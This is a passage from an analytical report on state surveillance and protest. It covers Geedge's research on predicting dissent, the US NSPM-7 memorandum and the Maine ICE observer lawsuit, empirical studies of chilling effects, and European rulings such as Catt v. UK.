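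Benson and Goldstein conclude that export controls slowed the work, and want stricter ones. The explicit complaint about GPUs supports their conclusion better than timing alone would. But engineers also choose knowledge graphs because they need little computing power and are easy to check, and it is impossible to tell from the leak how far Geedge would have got with unlimited chips. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026), a New York Times report of June 1, also describes a company that struggled while the restrictions were in place. It covers the same research, so it is not separate confirmation. The United States has since allowed vetted Chinese customers to buy some more advanced chips, but Beijing blocked the first large orders, partly to encourage Chinese chipmakers.

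All of this was research. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 10* says there is no evidence that Geedge has finished or deployed the technology, and nobody outside the company knows how accurate it is. Geedge may have made progress since 2024 or given up.

Geedge has sold network security software to foreign customers including Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. According to Tibetan Review, the software lets governments carry out mass surveillance on mobile networks, and Geedge's tools can flag people who try to get around censorship. The leak does not show that any of the four countries received a tool for predicting dissent. Benson and Goldstein worry that China could secretly gain access to the data that such systems collect abroad, though they say the leaked files contain no evidence of this.

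### Control without accuracy

Vendors have an interest in making prediction sound better than it is. *China's security state sells an AI dream* (Wang, 2025) reports from a conference in Beijing where companies pitched AI to police officers from all over the country. One chief executive suggested that software could help police understand a person's state of mind from medical history, online shopping and smart appliances. It was hard to tell how many of the products worked.

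Some researchers think accuracy matters less than one might expect. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao of the University of California San Diego told Wang that surveillance "doesn't need to achieve a very high accuracy" to have the desired effect, because people who believe they are being watched will think twice. Noam Yuchtman, an economist at the London School of Economics, told The New York Times that where officials are not accountable, a system that keeps sending police to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest, even if it predicts badly.

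Fear discourages protest only if protesting makes punishment more likely. Suppose police detain 30 of every 100 people who petition and one of every 100 who do not. Staying at home is much safer, even if the police are very bad at predicting who will petition next. If they detained 30 of every 100 people in both groups, staying at home would protect nobody. A government can therefore deter protest without accurate forecasts, but it must catch a good share of the people who defy it, or make everyone think it does. Cameras and ticket records let it do this, and they are much more dependable than any forecast of who will dissent.

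Bad predictions can spread the fear more widely. People who do not know what will get them flagged may give up not only politics but also phone calls abroad or going out at night. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant whom the authorities sent to question flagged residents in Xinjiang, remembered people whose "eyes filled with fear". Researchers have tried to measure how much protest this prevents, using statistics on surveillance and unrest.

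False alarms also hurt the government because they take up officers' time and frighten people out of telling officials what is wrong. Harsh treatment can also create the opposition it was meant to prevent, as it seems to have done in Bangladesh in 2024. The authorities in Jiangsu put the cost of stopping the Yangs' "abnormal petitioning" at about $37,000. Yang Guoliang's relatives have cut off contact with him because police follow him. But his wife and daughter went back to Beijing with him in early 2026, and on March 3 undercover police reportedly took all three of them home again.

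## American immigration enforcement and its observers, 2025–2026

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop political violence before it happens. Four months later, agents making immigration arrests in Maine told people filming them that they would go on a domestic terrorist watchlist. Trump's order calls for a kind of prediction, but the agents in Maine mostly identified and recorded people. Nobody has yet shown that they were acting on the order.

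### What NSPM-7 tells agencies to do

Trump signed a national security presidential memorandum known as NSPM-7 on September 25, 2025, about two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), attributes recent political violence to "sophisticated, organized campaigns" rather than to isolated attackers. It lists beliefs supposedly common to this violence: anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality.

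Only support for overthrowing the government comes close to describing violence. The rest are opinions, some very vague, and almost no one who holds them will ever attack anyone.

The memorandum calls for a strategy that lets police "intervene in criminal conspiracies before they result in violent political acts". It also orders the Attorney General to identify behaviours, "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" common to the organisations behind such acts, so that agents can prevent "potential violent activity". The result would be a checklist, more like the FBI's old criteria for its Security Index than a statistical model. The memorandum mentions no scoring software and does not require anyone to test whether the indicators work.

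The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes the strategy's aim as dismantling "all stages of organized political violence". The Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which the FBI works with other agencies, have the main role. They are to investigate people who commit, plan or recruit for political violence, and the funders and employees of organisations that aid it. The Treasury is to trace the money, and the Internal Revenue Service is to refer suspect charities for prosecution.

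The presidential memorandum NSPM-7 gives the government no new legal powers. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), a report for the campaign group Free Press, calls the memorandum a blueprint for suppressing dissent but accepts that it creates no new authority. The Attorney General may recommend that a group be labeled a "domestic terrorist organization", but the State and Treasury Departments can designate only foreign groups. Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an order applying the label to antifa, a loose network of anti-fascist activists with no leaders or formal membership. *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the order only as "purporting to designate" antifa.

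The memorandum can change which cases agents open first. Haas (2026), in *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'*, describes it as a major departure from a counterterrorism policy that had mainly targeted foreign threats. The memorandum's priorities include assault and rioting, but also trespass and "civil disorder". Helen's sit-in in the bank lobby led to a trespass charge. It should not count as terrorism, because the federal definition, which the memorandum cites elsewhere, covers only crimes dangerous to human life. But an agent who read only the list of priorities might think it did.

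### Two mornings in South Portland

In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began an operation in Maine that it named "Catch of the Day". DHS announced a target list of 1,400 people, and agents arrested more than 200 in the first week. Local residents went out to watch and film the arrests. Two of them, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, sued in February. Their case, Hilton v. Noem, became Hilton v. Mullin when Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as homeland security secretary.

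*Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 2026) bases its account of events largely on the women's sworn statements and videos. On January 21 Hilton filmed an arrest in the car park of a Home Depot in South Portland. Agents told her not to come closer, and she obeyed. One then drove his vehicle in front of her to block her view. Another held a phone about six inches from her face and asked a colleague which car she had come in. An agent told Hilton that if she kept "coming to things like this" she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist", and that agents would come to her house that night.

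Two days later Fagan parked several car lengths from a group of agents and began to film. One agent appeared to film her face and another her number plate. When she asked why they were taking her information, an agent replied, "We have a nice little database. And now you're considered a domestic terrorist."

Other residents said when they followed agents' vehicles at a distance, the agents drove to their homes. One agent told an observer, "We know where you live." The agents probably found the addresses by looking up the observers' number plates, which does not involve predicting anyone's behavior.

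DHS has tools to identify people quickly. According to the complaint, an app called Mobile Fortify compares a photograph of someone's face with about 200 million government images, and DHS keeps the photograph and the location where the agent took it for 15 years. A second app, Mobile Companion, scans a number plate and shows where cameras have recorded the car before. It can also return the owner's address, associates and social-media activity, and alert an agent when a camera records the car again. But the women's lawyers conceded in March that they did not know whether the agents in South Portland had used either app, or even whether the phones were the agents' own.

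The government told the court that the agents had made "empty threats" contrary to DHS policy, which forbids profiling people for exercising their First Amendment rights. ICE searched its databases and reported that neither woman was in them or under investigation. A supervisor said he neither approved nor condoned the remarks to Fagan and was considering discipline. Another official, Jeffery Barbero, wrote that the agents filming at Home Depot had felt "encroached" upon and that a driver who often ignored traffic lights had tailed them earlier. He said they took pictures in case they needed to investigate later.

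That is a reasonable motive for agents to note the plate of a car that has been following them, but it does not explain why an agent would threaten to visit a woman who had stopped where he told her to.

### Why the judge refused emergency relief

Hilton and Fagan asked for a temporary restraining order to bar the government from collecting their data, putting them on a watchlist or retaliating against them. Judge John Woodcock refused on March 23, 2026. He found the women's accounts "detailed and credible", but said they had so far proved only that some agents broke DHS policy on two days.

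The women had no evidence that a database of observers existed or that they were in it. Woodcock noticed that the government had been careful not to deny having one, saying only that these two women "were not placed on any database". But at this stage the women had to produce the evidence.

Hilton and Fagan also had to show a real and immediate threat that agents would do it again. In a similar case in Los Angeles, journalists, legal observers and protesters had filed nearly 50 statements, and the court could also cite public remarks by Noem endorsing the agents' conduct. Hilton and Fagan had two statements of their own, three other residents' stories and some news reports, while the government said it had reminded agents of the rules. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Woodcock that they had passed up chances to observe agents since January, but had submitted no evidence of this. Woodcock added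 that "subjective apprehensions" would not be enough anyway, much as the Supreme Court had held about the Army's files in *Laird v. Tatum*.

The requested order was also too vague. To obey it, agents would have had to recognise two particular women and guess what a judge would consider peaceful observation. Woodcock stressed that he was not condoning what the videos showed. He wrote that training and discipline might be enough if a few agents were defying their agency, but that an agency-wide policy of suppressing speech would call for much more from a court. He did not yet know which was happening.

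### A phone call and a border stop

Carlyn Williams and Polyxenia Pantos, a married couple, joined the lawsuit in April. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. According to its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), someone from DHS called Williams on January 20 and warned that Pantos might go on a "domestic terrorist" watchlist if the couple kept observing agents. They had been driving Williams's car, which may be why the caller had her number. Border officers later detained both women and put them through extra screening when they returned from Canada.

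After several months of discovery, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction on October 2. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that the caller, an agent identified as J.C., classified Williams in an investigative database. A redaction hides the label he chose. Her records are in ICM, ICE's case-management system, and TECS, a database that officers use to check people entering the country. The plaintiffs say that the entry, though only about Williams, caused border officers to detain both her and Pantos.

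In the motion, J.C. warned during the call that Williams could go on the watchlist, but in the complaint the warning was about Pantos. The discrepancy matters little for the border stop, but it is a reason to treat both filings as one side's account.

The motion makes further allegations:

- J.C. tried to create a similar record for Hilton and failed, but succeeded in labelling other people at the Home Depot for being "professional protestors".
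- When a team reported where it was taking some observers, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home."
- A witness testifying on the department's behalf said that agents who lead observers home are acting within their job, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.
- The agents received no relevant training and no discipline.
- In June 2026 an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped outside.

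If J.C. did label Williams, the government can no longer claim that all of the threats were empty. Its statement that Hilton was not in a database could still be true, because the plaintiffs themselves say J.C. failed to add her. The testimony about leading people home is the more damaging allegation, because the government had told Woodcock that the agents were acting on their own.

The motion also contains some evidence for the government. Before the operation, a deputy field office director told agents to let people exercise their First Amendment rights, and an email told them to give anyone who interfered one warning before an arrest. Courts allow police to act against people whose filming gets in their way, so the dispute is partly about whether agents could tell interference from watching, or tried to. The plaintiffs examined only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine, so the practice could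 be wider than they allege or largely confined to those teams.

This time the plaintiffs are asking for a court order that is easier to enforce, because an agent will know whether he is driving to an observer's house, even if he might find it hard to decide whether she is peaceful. They want Williams's records archived and the label removed. They also want the court to forbid the government to act against them using data it collected because they were observing, and to stop agents from threatening them with watchlists or leading them to their own homes.

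The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Its detailed answer to the October allegations is hard to assess because much of the evidence on both motions is sealed or heavily redacted, as are many of the government's reasons for the secrecy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026) reports that the newspaper asked the court on October 23 to open the records. Protect Democracy's case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), lists filings up to October 16 and no ruling on the injunction, and Woodcock does not appear to have ruled since.

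The lawsuit has also led to a dispute over the observers' records. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* shows that in August the plaintiffs claimed a First Amendment right to withhold some documents from the government. The government objected and attached exhibits that included training material about whistles and a list of participants in a chat. By challenging the government's file on observers, the plaintiffs risked giving it material for a better one, although a defendant is entitled to evidence about the people suing it.

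### Is there a protester database?

ICE denies having a database of protesters. In a letter to Congress reported in June 2026, the agency's recently departed head said that it collects data on people suspected of potentially unlawful activity (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). Those people could include protesters.

Both statements may be accurate. An agency does not need a separate database of protesters if agents can enter them in the system it uses for smugglers and fraudsters, as J.C. allegedly did with Williams. A protester would then learn very little from the denial. "Potentially unlawful" is also a low standard, since an agent could say it applies to someone with a camera who the agent thinks might get in the way.

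The Intercept (2026) sued DHS on June 24 after the department failed to produce records about the surveillance of protesters and restrictions on their travel. It cites an agent in Minnesota who photographed an observer's number plate and reportedly said that "this person is gonna have a hard time traveling from now on". Another observer said in a sworn statement that she lost membership of two trusted-traveller schemes three days after encountering agents. The timing is suspicious, but the government can withdraw membership for other reasons, and the requested records might show why it did so. The Intercept treats as fact the existence of a database that it calls a "secret list of activists". The incidents make some kind of record-keeping likely, but they do not establish that there is a single list.

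In September the campaign group Common Cause brought a much broader case, accusing federal agencies of illegally watching and intimidating observers across the country (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*). The case may produce the evidence of a wider pattern that Woodcock found lacking in March.

### Labels without scores

Videos show agents in Maine recording Hilton and Fagan and threatening them with watchlists. Agents called the women terrorists or said they would be added to a terrorist list. The government acknowledged that some of the images were still on the agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit required it to preserve them. It is less certain what labels the databases contain, because the public cannot see most of the evidence.

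There is no evidence of a working score that predicts what an observer will do. The complaint mentions the Border Patrol's program for flagging drivers with suspicious travel patterns, but nobody has shown that observers' data goes into it. According to the plaintiffs, an agent personally chose a label for Williams, and border officers later acted on it. ICM, which Palantir built, is a case-management system, and a field for classifying a person does not predict what that person will do.

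Later readers can still treat a label as a prediction. A border officer who sees one may assume that a colleague had good reason to think the traveller dangerous, but cannot tell from a single word whether she threatened someone or held up a phone in a car park. The public does not know how many observers J.C. labelled, or whether any of them went on to commit a crime.

### The case for acting early

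Federal officials faced real attacks. The White House cites Kirk's murder, the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024, two attempts on Trump's life that year and a 2022 attempt on a Supreme Court justice's life. The day before Trump signed NSPM-7, a gunman shot several people at an ICE facility in Dallas. That July, a gunman had wounded a police officer outside the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas, and prosecutors later won convictions over the attack.

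Prairieland is probably the best example for defenders of the memorandum, because it involved a group rather than a lone attacker. If agents had found evidence of the plan a week earlier, almost everyone would have wanted them to use it. Jindia and Benavidez instead present the prosecution as the government imposing its blueprint on dissenters. They are right to ask what prosecutors treated as evidence of terrorism, since private messages and political pamphlets are poor evidence by themselves, but the shooting was a serious crime regardless of what the defendants had been reading.

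The attacks provide weaker support for the memorandum's list of beliefs. The memorandum notes that Kirk's alleged killer engraved anti-fascist phrases on his bullets. Police learned this after the murder, so it could help explain the motive but not warn of the attack.

The White House also reports that attacks on ICE officers rose by more than 1,000 per cent from the same period a year earlier, but its memorandum gives no counts. ICE was making more arrests in public, so some increase was likely even if each encounter was no more dangerous than before. The figure is a good reason to protect officers, but it does not measure what share of observers attack them.

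Political violence also comes from people whose beliefs are not on NSPM-7's list. Jindia and Benavidez cite FBI and DHS reports that white supremacists have been the most lethal domestic terrorists since 2017, and acknowledge that attacks on right-wing figures rose in 2025. Defenders can fairly say that a government should respond to a recent rise as well as to the long-run total. But a strategy meant to prevent violence in general would need indicators for both kinds, and NSPM-7 lists beliefs from only one side.

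### Who defines the threat

Critics mainly argue that whoever defines the threat can turn a forecast of violence into a list of opponents. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum essentially adds non-profit groups and activists to Trump's list of enemies within. Jindia and Benavidez say the memorandum's lack of fixed definitions lets officials apply it to any ideology they oppose.

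The memorandum's wording only partly supports this. Most of its instructions concern crimes, and it defines some of those crimes narrowly. It defines doxing, for example, as exposing someone's private or identifying information "with the explicit intent" of getting others to harass or attack them. Filming an arrest and posting the video does not fit that definition.

Officials have used much broader definitions of doxing, violence and domestic terrorism. Shortly before the memorandum, an assistant secretary at DHS described filming ICE officers and posting the footage online as doxing, according to the plaintiffs' motion in Maine. In July 2025 Noem had called filming agents on operations "violence". The Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* reproduces later federal guidance that counts conspiracies to "impede" law enforcement as domestic terrorism. An agent in Maine had told one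 observer, "You're impeding an operation." Two neighbours who agree to film an arrest could therefore fall under a counterterrorism priority if an agent decides they are in the way, even if they have threatened no one.

The warning to Hilton is the critics' clearest evidence. The agent told her she would go on a watchlist if she kept attending "things like this", and did not mention violence. If agents also labelled people "professional protestors", as the plaintiffs allege, they were recording how often people protested and treating it as a threat.

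The known cases fall far short of a national list of the government's opponents. They involve a small number of observers, most of them at immigration operations, and millions of people who oppose the government's immigration policy have never attracted an agent's attention. American courts can also order officials to explain themselves, as Woodcock's court did, and prosecutors must convince a jury. None of those protections helped the Yangs in China or the people whom the Xinjiang platform flagged. But the American protections work slowly, and Williams had been through the border stop before a court heard her complaint.

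The argument applies to any party in power. A future president could write a memorandum listing hostility to immigrants and distrust of the federal government as common threads of political violence, which would cast suspicion on millions of peaceful conservatives. Adding right-wing beliefs to NSPM-7 would make it more even-handed but would not help agents find attackers. Agents would do better to apply the Counter Extremism Project's advice about data centres here too, and look at conduct rather than opposition alone.

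DHS policy forbids keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, including by lawfully protesting, except when the records are pertinent to authorised law enforcement activity. If officials can decide that filming an arrest impedes it or is a form of violence, the exception will cover the people the policy is meant to protect.

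## Whether surveillance deters people from protest

Surveillance can shrink a protest without any arrests if it leads enough people to stay home. The lawyer for the Maine observers told a judge that the observers had passed up chances to watch immigration agents, but such decisions are difficult to prove and even more difficult to count. Several studies have found that people read, search or say less after learning about surveillance or being reminded of it, but most of the measured effects are small, and very few studies measure protest itself.

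### How a chill works and why it is hard to see

A chilling effect starts when people believe they are being watched, whether or not they are. Someone who thinks police are photographing a lawful rally may stay away for fear of a police visit, a lost job or trouble at the border. Others may go but carry a blander sign or leave their phone at home.

The fear can also spread, because a smaller crowd achieves less and leaves each person in it more exposed. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted on a socially controversial question. When the researchers linked names to votes, abstentions rose from 21.7 to 37.1 per cent, and the share expressing the controversial position fell from 43.4 to 22.9 per cent.

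Under another rule, students chose what share of the other votes had to agree with their own before it became public. Those who took the controversial position typically asked for 75 per cent. Participation and controversial voting were close to their levels under secret voting, even though a third of the participants had their votes revealed. This suggests that the students mostly feared standing alone. The finding may not apply to police surveillance, because the students were hiding their votes from one another, and police can punish a whole crowd.

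Outside a laboratory, it is hard to measure how many people surveillance deters from protesting, because those who stay away leave no record. A count of 900 marchers does not show whether another 100 stayed home out of fear, disliked the rain or never meant to come. Surveys help only partly, since some people will blame surveillance for a choice they would have made anyway, and others will hide their fear from an interviewer, especially where surveillance is heaviest. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong, noted that there was very little large-scale research on how self-censorship changes political discussion online. The deterrent effect is also hard to challenge in American courts, since under *Laird v. Tatum* a subjective chill is not enough to sue.

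### What activists told the United Nations

In April 2026, Gina Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, published a report on the subject (A/HRC/62/45). It draws on *Pushed into the Shadows*, a study by Romero and two academics based in Britain, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, the three gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists across 84 states, all of whom had been targeted by some form of digital surveillance.

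In many reported cases, activists changed how they worked but did not give up. Organisers toned down demonstrations, and groups removed critical words from their publications and reports to donors, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*. Some presented human rights work as neutral "aid". Romero's *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (2026) describes organisations that paid salaries in cryptocurrency and travelled to hold sensitive meetings in person. Others deleted their websites and archives to protect staff, according to Romero's *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026). Groups that left social media became harder for donors to find.

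Surveillance can also isolate people within a movement. Romero's *Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health* (2026) reports that colleagues stopped texting activists whose phones had spyware because they feared the authorities would start watching them too. A researcher who only counted marches would miss these effects, because a movement can hold as many marches as before while recruiting fewer people and saying less.

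The study cannot show how common these changes are. It had fewer than two participants per state on average, and because all of them were targets, it provides little evidence of how an ordinary person reacts to a camera in a square. The sample could be biased in either direction. People whom surveillance harmed badly may have been keener to testify, but someone who went to one rally, took fright and never returned would have been hard to find. Smaller studies have the same difficulty. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), for example, reports interviews with 13 people involved in opposing an oil pipeline in Uganda, 11 of whom were protesters the authorities had already arrested or detained. The interviews can therefore show how committed protesters cope, but not how many others stayed away.

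Romero also makes two claims that need more than activists' testimony. The first is that surveillance directly caused depression and post-traumatic stress among activists. It may well have contributed, but some of them also faced break-ins and threatening calls, and the effects of these are hard to separate from those of surveillance. The second is that governments carefully designed the fear. Activists can describe being afraid, but proving what officials intended would take documents or testimony from the officials.

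The study argues that looking for a single cause is a mistake, because activists experience spyware, face recognition and infiltration as parts of one system. They probably do, but a legislature deciding whether to ban one tool still needs to know how much that tool adds to the deterrent effect.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after the news.

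Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and eco-terrorism, chosen from a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. In its usual form, the method estimates

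views = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where t is the month, T is June 2013, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The first two terms continue the old trend. The sudden change is c, and d is the change in slope. Penney found an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent.

The raw figures, which Common Dreams (2016) took from Reuters, show a similar pattern. Monthly views fell from 3.0 million to 2.2 million, and 14 months later they were still below 2.5 million. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the long-term decline but not a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is a more serious complication, because it may have sent extra readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures and made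 the fall look bigger.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in June 2013. Searches for terms that independent raters had judged sensitive fell by about 5 per cent. Google provides only relative search volumes, not counts, and some people may have moved their searches elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues later found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose sharply from June 2013.

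The studies also differ on how long the effect lasted. Sören Preibusch looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of the privacy browser Tor up to January 2014, and found that new privacy habits "faded quickly". Penney's data, which cover a longer period, suggest a more lasting change, at least for reading about terrorism. Neither result shows whether anyone stayed away from a march, and marching takes more commitment than reading an encyclopedia article.

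### Reminding people that they are watched

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news by reminding randomly chosen people of it. The largest recent experiment, reported in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026), surveyed 5,025 people online in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some read that the government might be able to see what they did online, some read that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read ordinary instructions. All were then asked whether it was justified to take part in protests for political change.

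| Answer | Ordinary instructions | Surveillance reminder | Promise of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 32.3% | 29.8% | 32.7% |
| Not justified | 39.1% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Prefer not to answer | 28.6% | 32.6% | 29.4% |

The reminder raised refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the protest question and two questions about Russia, and most of the effect came from the protest question. A promise of privacy made no measurable difference. Refusals rose by about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and by 1 point among everyone else.

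The total effect of surveillance in Kazakhstan could be much larger than 3.3 points, because the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder of it. Even without that reminder, more than a quarter of people refused to answer the protest question, some perhaps from fear. The most frightened may never have opened the survey. On the other hand, people give up nothing by ticking "prefer not to answer", so those who do might still go to a protest they cared about.

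*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that sent 827 people in Switzerland 19 prompts each over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a subject such as online dating or health apps, and about 70 per cent of the articles, assigned at random, also dealt with data collection. After reading one of those, people were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information about it were 13 per cent lower.

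Participants who received more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than the others, which might mean that the effect wears off. But most participants received a similar number, so the comparison was weak. The articles also barely changed how watched the Swiss participants felt, since they already felt quite watched.

In an American experiment by Stoycheff (2023), summarised by Festic and colleagues, 540 participants saw website notices about either surveillance or censorship. Both notices worsened people's mood, but only the surveillance notice led them to hold back. Stoycheff's 2016 study is often cited for the idea that surveillance produces a "spiral of silence" on sensitive subjects. None of these experiments measured whether anyone went to a protest.

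### Fewer protests in Chinese cities

Two studies of China come closer to measuring protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments bought more face-recognition systems after unrest, and that less unrest followed the purchases. Waves of protest usually subside anyway, so the purchases may not have caused the decline. The researchers also looked at weather that normally brings people into the streets, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already bought the systems than elsewhere.

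*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, examines cameras and face recognition separately. It compares the locations of cameras, which software found in 8.2 million street photographs, with those of 136,330 protests. The density of cameras had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places there were fewer protests within 200 metres and possibly a few more between 200 and 400 metres away, so cameras seem to have moved some protests a short distance.

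Cities with more capacity for face recognition had markedly fewer protests, particularly if they also had many cameras. The researchers attribute this mainly to police identifying organisers and stopping them before a protest can grow. If so, many of the missing protests are not evidence of a chilling effect, because the people who would have joined never had the chance to decide. The finding is also only an association, and cities that buy face recognition may differ in other ways, such as how harshly they police protest or how thoroughly they censor reports of it.

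### Why people protest anyway

Sceptics can point to many people who carry on despite knowing about surveillance. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* mentions a 2007 survey in which 70.7 per cent of Muslim Americans believed that the government monitored them online, yet 89.1 per cent had changed nothing. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people before and after the national security law took effect and found no direct chilling effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear was associated with greater care about privacy and more political activity on Facebook. People may under-report their fear in such surveys, but they have less obvious reason to exaggerate activity that the law could punish.

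Surveillance did not prevent mass protest in Kazakhstan either. The government had extensive powers to monitor the internet, and in 2019 it briefly required people to install a certificate that could let it decrypt their traffic. Protests over corruption and inequality still grew to an unprecedented scale in January 2022. The authorities arrested thousands of people, and hundreds died.

Surveillance can deter people from routine marches even if it does not deter them from a large uprising. Suppose people march only if their anger exceeds the risk they see in marching, with both rated from 0 to 10. People whose anger is 2 would march when the risk is 1, but they stay at home when cameras raise it to 3. If a scandal then adds 3 points to everyone's anger, they march despite the cameras.

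Repression can also make a crowd grow if it raises anger more than risk. If police beat some of the marchers, the risk might rise from 3 to 5, but if videos of the beatings add 3 points of anger, more people will come the next day. This may have happened in Bangladesh in 2024. The backlash argument is strongest for visible violence, however, and much surveillance is hidden. People who don't know about a quiet visit to an organiser have no reason to be angry about it.

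Protesters also adapt to surveillance. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a paper from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that protest that shields people's identities could become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations, and that governments may gain a lasting advantage if it doesn't. Masks and encrypted chats protect people who already know one another, but Romero notes that groups that rely on trusted circles struggle to recruit anyone new.

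### Does prediction add to the fear?

A camera at a rally gives people a fairly clear warning that police may find out who went, but people who are scored in secret can't tell what to avoid. Suppose Helen learns that police score activists, but not how. Her score might depend on going to a rally, writing an angry post, or being friends with somebody police have arrested. To be safe she would have to give up all three, even if police ignore some of them. Avoiding politics did not protect people in Xinjiang, where the police platform tagged them for studying abroad.

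Not knowing what raises her score could also make Helen less careful, because missing one rally will hardly make her safer if anything might raise it. If she has never heard of the score, it cannot frighten her, though police can still use it to stop her.

*Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that systems looking for suspicious behaviour could flag "erratic actions" that result from a disability, or even a prosthetic limb. Some disabled people cannot change what the software might flag, so those who fear being flagged could avoid it only by staying away from protests. The article acknowledges that there may not yet be much evidence of how such tools affect protesters in general.

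No study appears to have directly tested whether predictive policing deters people from protest more than other surveillance already does. In INCLO's *Summary of Joint Submission for UNSR Report on Surveillance and Protest* (2025), civil-liberties groups list predictive analytics, face recognition and drones among the tools that deter people from protesting, but their claim is about all the tools together. Romero's report recommends a strict prohibition on predictive policing. According to Computer Weekly, the study behind it says that algorithmic analysis "unlocks the true power of digital surveillance" by letting authorities infer people's politics and relationships from scattered data. That ability might make prediction more frightening, but the testimony came from people facing many kinds of surveillance at once.

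The Kazakh experiment offers an indirect clue. The reminder made people more likely to refuse the question about protest but not one about working long hours, so they seem to have kept quiet where they recognised a danger. A secret score would make the danger harder to recognise, so people might keep quiet about more subjects, or they might not realise they had anything to fear. The weak reaction among Kazakhs who followed only domestic media fits the second possibility, although Karpa notes that many of them may already have been censoring themselves.

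Researchers could test whether predictive scoring has a chilling effect beyond that of recording who attends rallies. They could tell one randomly chosen group that police keep such records, and tell another that police also use the records to score people's future risk. They could then invite everyone to a real, lawful rally and compare turnout between the two groups.

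## European court rulings and the EU ban on some crime prediction

European activists are better placed to challenge surveillance than Americans, who cannot sue merely because it frightens them. The European Court of Human Rights treats a police file on someone as an intrusion in itself, which the government then has to justify. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the European Union. It has ruled against Britain for keeping records of a peaceful protester and against Russia for using face recognition to trace one. Neither case concerned prediction, but Germany's constitutional court and the EU's lawmakers have set limits on it.

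### John Catt and the "Extremism database"

John Catt, who was born in 1925, had been active in the peace movement since 1948. In 2005 he began going to protests by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close an arms factory in Brighton. Some of these protests involved serious disorder. Police twice arrested Catt for obstructing the highway, but no court ever convicted him of anything.

In 2010 Catt asked the police what information they held on him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), they disclosed 66 entries from a database on "domestic extremism", mostly giving his name, address, date of birth and presence at a protest. Thirteen entries had nothing to do with Smash EDO, including one that placed him at a trade union conference. The police refused to delete the entries and gave no reason.

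The police defended these records as an aid to prediction. In 2015 they told Catt that the records helped to "manage a future risk of crime", and that he might be the victim of such crime. The Court of Appeal in London understood the aim was to predict where Smash EDO would protest next, how many people would come and what tactics they would use. The court could not see how notes on Catt helped with this, and found it striking that the officer in charge never said they had.

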